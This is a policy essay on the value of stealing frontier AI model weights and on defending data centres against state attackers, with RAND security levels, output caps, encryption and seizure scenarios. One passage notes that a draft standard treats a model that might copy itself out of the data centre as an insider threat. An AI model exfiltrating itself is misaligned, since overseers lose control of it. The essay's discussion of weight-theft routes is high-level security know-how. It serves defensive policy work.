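One simple way to put a number on a theft is to ask how much sooner the thief gets an ability. Let L be the stolen model's lead, meaning the time the thief would have needed to get an equally good model without stealing one. Let D be the delay between the theft and the day the thief can use the model properly. The time gained, G, is then

G = L − D

Suppose that on 1 January a state steals a model it could have matched by 1 April, so L is three months. Its engineers have the model working by 1 February, so D is one month. The state gets the capability two months early.

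Now suppose the state steals an unreleased model that is six months further ahead. L is then nine months, and with the same delay the state gains eight months.

| Assumed theft | L (months) | D (months) | G (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, thief has chips and software ready | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public model, thief has to wait for chips | 3 | 4 | None |
| Unreleased model, thief has chips and software ready | 9 | 1 | 8 |
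| Unreleased model, thief has to wait for chips | 9 | 4 | 5 |

These inputs are all assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In this example, obstacles to using a stolen model, such as a shortage of chips, matter most when the lead is short. Three more months of delay would eliminate the thief's whole gain from the public model, but a thief who took the unreleased model would still gain five months. A developer with limited money for security would therefore do better to spend it first on its unreleased models.

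### How large the lead is

Governments don't publish how far behind they are in AI, so the best public substitute is the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models, whose weights developers keep on their own servers.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured this gap with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

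The gap depends on the day it is measured as well as on the model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared.

Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Its score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. With a one-month delay, a thief would gain five to six months from a lead of that size.

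Other measurements mostly fall between these figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may not always be wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse when it tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model matched one from December 2025 in general ability but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. AISI also found a four-month gap on short cybersecurity tasks, though the gap was nearly seven months on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because closed models improved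 sharply at cybersecurity in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was level with models from before that jump, and AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

That caution applies to all of these gaps. They measure how long ago the leaders had the followers' current capability, whereas L is the time the followers will need to match the leaders' current capability. The two are equal only if the followers keep improving at the pace the leaders did.

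A model's lead can sometimes be estimated afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, and Epoch AI's index still had GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in this one ability, though perhaps slightly too short.

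Public test scores may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work. When Epoch AI gave models tasks drawn from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind on which the top closed models did best.

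A particular state's L can differ considerably from any of these figures. A state with no AI industry can download Kimi like anyone else, so its L is roughly the time until somebody publishes a model as good as the stolen one, which depends on decisions made in other countries. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, the state's L could grow from months to years even if its own abilities stayed the same. Sella Nevo's suggestion to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that a theft might be worth years looks too high for a public model today, but it could become right again if publication stopped.

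A state with strong laboratories may have a shorter L because some of its best models may be unpublished, but American developers have unpublished models too. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, and an unreleased model's lead is the hardest for outsiders to measure. The nine-month estimate in the example above could easily be off by three months in either direction.

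### How long the delay is

The four weapons copied from captured examples took roughly two to three years to reproduce. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA models suggests a much shorter delay for model weights. Meta announced the models on 24 February, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

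Other people soon adapted the models. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford University introduced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. As academics, they could get the weights from Meta without the leak, but a thief could have done the same work with the same file. The leak also effectively made LLaMA public. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts a timeline of key open-weight models with LLaMA, although Meta had not opened it to everyone.

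Outsiders needed about a week to run the model on ordinary computers. A thief with AI chips could have run it almost immediately, because Meta had published the model's architecture and the software for running it. Someone who steals a closed model may have to steal the architecture and software separately or work them out.

Size limits the comparison even more. The model that people ran on laptops had 7 billion weights, and the largest LLaMA had 65 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes and Kimi K3 5.6 terabytes. No laptop can run a model that large at a useful speed. The model needs many linked chips, and engineers have to divide it among them without slowing it too much.

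LLaMA was also well behind the best models of its time, so the leak did not give anyone a frontier capability. Even Llama 2, its successor, released in July 2023, was far behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives Llama 2's largest version a score of 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, on a scale where the best result of the period is 100. The leak still mattered a great deal to hobbyists, because they had nothing as good.

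Thousands of those hobbyists worked on LLaMA in public and shared their fixes. An intelligence service that wants to keep its theft secret can't ask strangers for help, but it has money and full-time engineers, and by 2026 it could practise beforehand on open-weight models of a similar size. The one month assumed in the example is a guess. It seems reasonable for a state that has practised, but a state that had never run a large model would probably need longer.

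### What the formula leaves out

G measures only how much earlier a thief gets an ability, and some gains last much longer than the head start. A state that breaks into foreign networks during a two-month lead may keep its access for years, even after everyone has an equally good model.

A theft also gives defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In the roughly five months before attackers had anything similar, these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. If somebody had stolen the model in its first week and needed a month to get it running, defenders would have had about five weeks. In AISI's view, the gap between closed and open-weight models matters partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. A theft cuts that time from L to roughly D.

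The formula also leaves out any help the stolen model gives with AI research. Suppose the model lets the thief's researchers work m times as fast. They have this help for G months when they would otherwise have lacked it, so they do an extra (m − 1) × G months' worth of research. If m is 1.5, the two-month gain adds one month of research and the eight-month gain adds four.

Banerjee imagines a future internal model that makes research five times as fast. The same arithmetic gives 8 extra months for the public model and 32 for the unreleased one. Those results are probably too high, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and stealing a model does not give the thief any more chips. The owner's researchers have the model too, so the thief may still not catch up. But the calculation shows why an unreleased model that is good at research could be by far the most valuable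 one to steal.

Studying a model's weaknesses can be worthwhile even when L is zero. A state with an equally good model gains no time from stealing a rival's, but if the rival's armed forces rely on that model, the state would still like to know when the model makes mistakes. What the Americans learned from the captured Zero was useful for as long as Japan flew Zeros. What a thief learns about a model may likewise stay useful until the owner replaces it, or longer if the replacement has the same weakness.

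The formula also covers only a single theft. A thief who copies each new model stays about D behind the owner, however fast the owner improves, until someone notices.

### Are weights or insights worth more?

The formula also applies to stolen insights. L is then the time until the thief's own researchers would have had the same insight or read about it in a paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

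They consider certain insights more valuable in some respects than any single model, because a developer can use a better training method on every model it builds. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but it could have made all of its later models much more useful.

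An insight is valuable only to someone who can act on it, however. A thief with no chips, data or skilled engineers can do little with a training method except sell it. DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing, partly because of better methods, but it took a rich company to develop and use those methods. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the computing for one model's final training run. That excluded earlier research, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

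The Cipher Brief disagrees, calling the theft of unreleased models "the real risk to U.S. national interests". A stolen model could help a rival's armed forces immediately and speed up its AI research. Banerjee nearly agrees, but only about internal models that can speed up research.

The disagreement is partly about who the thief is. A state with no serious AI laboratory can use stolen weights but can't do much with a training method. A state with strong laboratories but too few chips gains more from the method. It is perhaps only months behind the public models, so their weights would save it little time, but a method that halves the computing needed for training would help it as much as doubling its chips.

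The disagreement is also about how much research a model can do. The weights of a model that only carries out its users' instructions are quite separate from the knowledge of how to build it. But if the model can invent training methods, a thief with the weights and enough chips can use it to produce new insights, which makes The Cipher Brief's position much stronger.

Public weights provide some evidence of how much a thief could learn from stolen ones. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data required by the official definition of open-source AI. Anyone who downloads these models is therefore in much the same position as a thief who got only the weights. Amazon had months to study Moonshot's Kimi K3 before publishing Ergo, and it was not short of chips, yet Ergo was about three months behind Moonshot's newest model.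 This is weak evidence, because Amazon may have had other priorities, but it suggests that a company with a rival's weights does not quickly learn to train an equally good model.

Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its algorithmic secrets too. A thief who has the secrets is less likely to have the weights, because some of the most important insights are short enough to overhear in a conversation, while the weights take up terabytes. A thief with both can run the stolen model while the thief's own researchers use the secrets to start on the next one, so an estimate based on the weights alone would be too low.

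## Protecting weights in data centres against states

The weights of the strongest models are kept in data centres, so a state that wants them has to get in through the network, recruit an insider or take over the building. In 2024 RAND published a framework for judging how well a developer can resist such attempts. Several later proposals build on it, including a 2026 draft standard for resisting the most capable states. No outside estimate puts any laboratory at that level yet.

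### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from governments, security companies and AI laboratories. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then worked out what a developer would need to stop each class. The resulting five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each include everything in the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
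|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Ordinary cloud security, login with more than a password, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a central management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few routes to the weights, several people's approval for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
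| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network for storing weights, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The same state can belong to either of the top two classes, depending on how badly it wants a particular model. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, gives the example of a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets. SL4 might be enough for that company, but a leading AI developer should expect to be much higher on the list. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people with expertise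 years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND also listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. The categories are running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access control, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but within reach of states, so a company with good defences against crime may never have prepared for them. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since even excellent network security won't stop a cleaner from walking out with a drive.

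The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even RAND's definition of SL5, the highest level, requires only that a developer could "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations.

### Progress since 2024

Writing for RAND in 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, with five matching levels and 44 kinds of attack. They say some of the measures might require government support and years of preparation.

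The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard of March 2026 concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force has since begun prototyping a mock installation, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, but that doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

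The US government is further behind. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) identifies threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, but makes only basic recommendations. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

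Laboratories' own commitments are vaguer. RAND noted in 2024 that developers had promised to match security to each model's danger but had not set out concrete measures. By July 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities*, Google DeepMind's safety framework specified confidential computing for its highest-risk models, Anthropic had co-published a paper on running models this way, and OpenAI had called for similar protection in AI chips. Google DeepMind's framework at least ties the measure to particular models, whereas Anthropic's paper and OpenAI's call do not commit either company to act.

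Outside estimates of the laboratories' security have barely changed in almost three years. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that others were far behind. The reviews that became public in December 2026 put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3.

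The laboratories may still have improved their security. Both talks gave personal estimates, and the later reviewers may have been stricter. RAND also defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so as attackers get better, a laboratory has to improve to stay at the same level. Still, an outside report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither laboratories nor data centres could keep weights from state attackers, and none of these estimates contradicts that finding.

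### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can start by reducing the number of places that hold the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some laboratories still had weights on their own laptops, a practice that RAND's SL2 rules out. The draft standard goes much further by putting every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", a separate part of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

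The Pentagon's experience supports this, since auditors found one armed service protecting a technology that another had left exposed. A developer can reduce its exposure by serving customers from a few well-guarded sites, although distant customers would wait slightly longer for answers and the company would have fewer sites to fall back on if one failed. An air force can't do the same without flying fewer aircraft, because every aircraft carries the secret parts.

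RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing the conflict by giving researchers an interface that lets them work with the model but not copy it. John Walker's case is a good argument for this, because the Navy gave him key lists that he could photograph.

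The draft standard also requires two people to approve important operations on the weights, and two to be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive rooms. It sets five levels of background checks, but says private checks may not be good enough. Government investigators can look into a person's finances and foreign contacts in more depth, and lying to them can be a crime. But the Navy had cleared Walker for secret work, so I would rely more on the two-person rule than on better vetting.

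AI laboratories also have a kind of insider that the Navy never had, because their models increasingly do research. The standard counts a model that might try to copy itself out of the data centre as an insider threat. Its first version has no measures specifically for this, though many of the defences against states would also help.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are enormous and a model's answers are usually small, so an owner can install hardware that caps how fast data leaves the enclave. A low enough cap makes copying the weights take too long to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices the attempt. Anti-tamper protection is also meant to delay an attacker, but its designers can rarely calculate the delay so directly.

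Suppose each user of a model receives ten pages of text a day, which is about 5,000 words or 30 kilobytes. A research model with 1,000 users then has to send out 30 megabytes a day. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at that amount, a thief would need more than 180 years to extract two terabytes of weights, even using the whole allowance. A public model with a million users needs a cap of 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief using all of it could extract the same weights in 67 days.

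A cap therefore protects an internal model much better than a public one, and an unreleased model is usually more valuable to steal. These figures are optimistic, though, because AI agents can produce far more than ten pages a day. To keep the cap low, the draft standard suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

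RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too. Some called it an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously harm those users. The example suggests that both groups could be right about different models.

A thief can compress model weights before smuggling them out, so the comparison with captured hardware such as a radar fails. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could cut the time needed to smuggle out a model's weights from months to days. An owner who caps the data leaving a data centre should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief.

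The same researchers studied ways to make weights harder to compress or find, but they thought forensic watermarking was the most promising defence. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy, and adding one takes few resources. It would help expose a company selling a stolen model, but would be much less useful against an intelligence service that kept the model to itself, because the owner would never get a copy to check.

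### Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting the stored weights and keeping the key elsewhere follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the owner assumes a thief will get the file. The draft standard suggests splitting the key between two people, so that neither can unlock the weights alone. Under that rule, Walker would have needed an accomplice from the start. He later recruited one, so splitting the key makes betrayal harder but doesn't rule it out. At SL5, RAND would also forbid any backup way to recover a key. This gives thieves one less way to get the key, but an owner who loses it also loses that copy of the model.

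The standard requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the traffic.

Confidential computing extends this protection to weights in use. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which software it is running and signs the record with its identity key. The owner's system checks the signature and the software, and sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both are as expected. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected area, where a hacker who controls the rest of the computer can't read them.

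The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly saw this as the next big step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use. Major cloud companies and chipmakers now offer versions of it. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers, according to *AI Security Priorities*.

This protection is weaker against an attacker who physically possesses the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. They want chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt everything they send to each other and have tamper protection wherever weights are readable. Anti-tamper designers face the same problem of physical possession when weapons are captured.

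However, a data centre has a big advantage over a missile or a drone because its chips can request the key each time they start instead of storing it. An owner who learns that someone has removed a chip or seized the building can refuse the request.

### Hardware that detects tampering

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a sealed, tamper-resistant case. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. Similar devices already protect cryptographic keys, but they contain fairly simple chips, and this one would need a full AI processor.

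The FIPS 140-3 standard was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Leading companies estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years away. Designers also have to keep the module fast enough to be useful, which perhaps means losing less than 10 per cent of performance.

In the Pentagon's audits, programmes that added anti-tamper protection late had more trouble and higher costs, which is a good argument for starting now. Thiergart and colleagues likewise urge laboratories to approach chip companies while new chips are still in early design. But the Pentagon can insist on the protection it wants because it pays for its weapons. An AI laboratory is usually one customer among many and may have to persuade a chip company that others will also pay for the extra security.

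A sealed module also wouldn't stop a captor from using the model inside if the model still answered questions. The captor could test it for weaknesses or train another model on its answers. *AI Security Priorities* describes this as an open problem that designers have to solve before the module can fully work.

### If a state seizes the data centre

RAND includes armed break-ins and military takeover in its list of attacks, but most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign government trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that security will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Research on seizure is at an early stage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) mainly sets out questions for papers due over the following nine months.

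A government that hosts a foreign data centre may not need soldiers to take model weights. Brookings points out that local law may let it demand data or order changes to how the site operates, and that even close allies' rules may conflict with American interests. The host can also prepare for years. It may control the power supply and the network connections, and the people who maintain the building may be its citizens.

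These risks became more pressing in May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure if companies built abroad. Another expert Transformer interviewed said the United States would be less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

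The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have proposed "digital embassies" for foreign governments, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. A special legal status could help a company resist a local court order. It would help much less if the host decided to break the agreement. China boarded the EP-3E despite the special legal status of military aircraft.

**An invading force.** Invaders may have less time to prepare than a host state, and the staff may see them coming. But invaders don't need to hide what they are doing, and they can take the machines away. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* argues that the attacks confirmed earlier fears about putting important AI infrastructure in the region.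 The attacks show that data centres are now military targets, but Iran never held the buildings, so they don't show what would happen to the weights after a capture.

Many defences against theft, such as two-person rules, guards and limits on network traffic, depend on the owner controlling the building. They do little once a state has seized it and can carry out the drives. Encryption should still protect the stored weights if the key is in another country and nobody on the site can retrieve it. Confidential computing might protect the weights on running machines for a while, but commercial versions do not claim to protect against this kind of physical attack.

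The owner would therefore want those machines to erase their keys and shut down before the captor reached them. Under the draft standard, a chip's response to tampering "may include zeroization", and each organisation decides the details. A company with sites in risky places would need a more definite plan. Captors can also get information from staff even once the equipment is secure, as North Korean interrogators did when they made a Pueblo crewman explain a cipher machine's manual.

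Nobody appears to have published a full test of such a plan. It is unclear whether thousands of machines would finish erasing their keys if the power and the network failed at the same moment, or how long the chips would withstand attacks by a state that had captured a whole building of them. That state could practise on far more chips than the handful of examples that most captors of weapons have had.

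The safest choice is to keep the most valuable weights out of exposed sites. Brookings suggests deciding which work can go to which countries and on what conditions. For example, a company could serve an older model from a risky location and keep its unreleased ones at home. It would lose some business if local customers wanted the best model, but a seizure would do it much less harm.

### Is SL5 achievable?

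In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) said that developers could now build SL5 data centres with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the newer design only runs finished models. It uses fixed software, limited connections, tight physical access and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make it unsuitable for many other uses.

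Developing a model at SL5 is much harder, because researchers constantly change their code and want to test the changes quickly. Under the draft standard, nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and every program would need testing and a digital signature before it ran there. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since the enclaves could not exchange large amounts of data over a network. The standard would limit the damage to research by letting people and AI models run less thoroughly checked experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves.

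Estimates of how much this would slow research are largely guesswork. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme separation of information common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of a company's budget, but said the estimate was rough. Having researchers try to do their normal work in a mock installation could provide better evidence.

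Forecasts of how long SL5 would take also differ. *AI Security Priorities* says private companies could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three, but SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. That means 2031 at the earliest, two or three years after the Task Force's target. This might be too late for the case that worries the Task Force most, a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

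**What governments could add.** The main economic argument for government involvement is that a company pays for its own security while much of the benefit goes to others. A company that spends heavily on SL5 may also fall behind rivals that don't. *AI Security Priorities* adds that governments have abilities that companies lack, such as counterintelligence and secure sites, and that no commercial testing team can fully imitate the most capable states. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, and the paper acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The argument about testing is still persuasive, because a laboratory can't learn much about its defences against a top state by hiring less capable attackers.

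Sella Nevo, one of the paper's senior authors, makes a similar case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The essay calls for a national effort, and the version on IFP's website gives the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, a part in auditing software. Leading laboratories can have billions of lines of code, so even finding the weak points is an enormous job.

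Other groups want the government to treat AI data centres as critical infrastructure, like power stations. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making them a separate sector with federal minimum standards for digital and physical security. ARI (2026) argues for a similar designation covering the whole AI sector. Designation could improve coordination, but RAND noted in 2024 that several foreign agencies could already penetrate American critical infrastructure. It would therefore have to bring more money and stricter requirements than existing sectors have.

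Government help could also slow the laboratories down. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. In its draft, the Task Force proposes private vetting to avoid this problem, but admits that government involvement may prove necessary. A government might also fail to guard the weights well. Ladish notes that China stole many of the F-35's plans partly through less secure contractors, even though the Pentagon had every reason to protect the plans.

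In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as more important than any single technical defence. Only a government can provide deterrence, since a company can't threaten sanctions or retaliation. But deterrence works only if the thief expects the owner to find out, so a government would still depend on the laboratories to detect theft.
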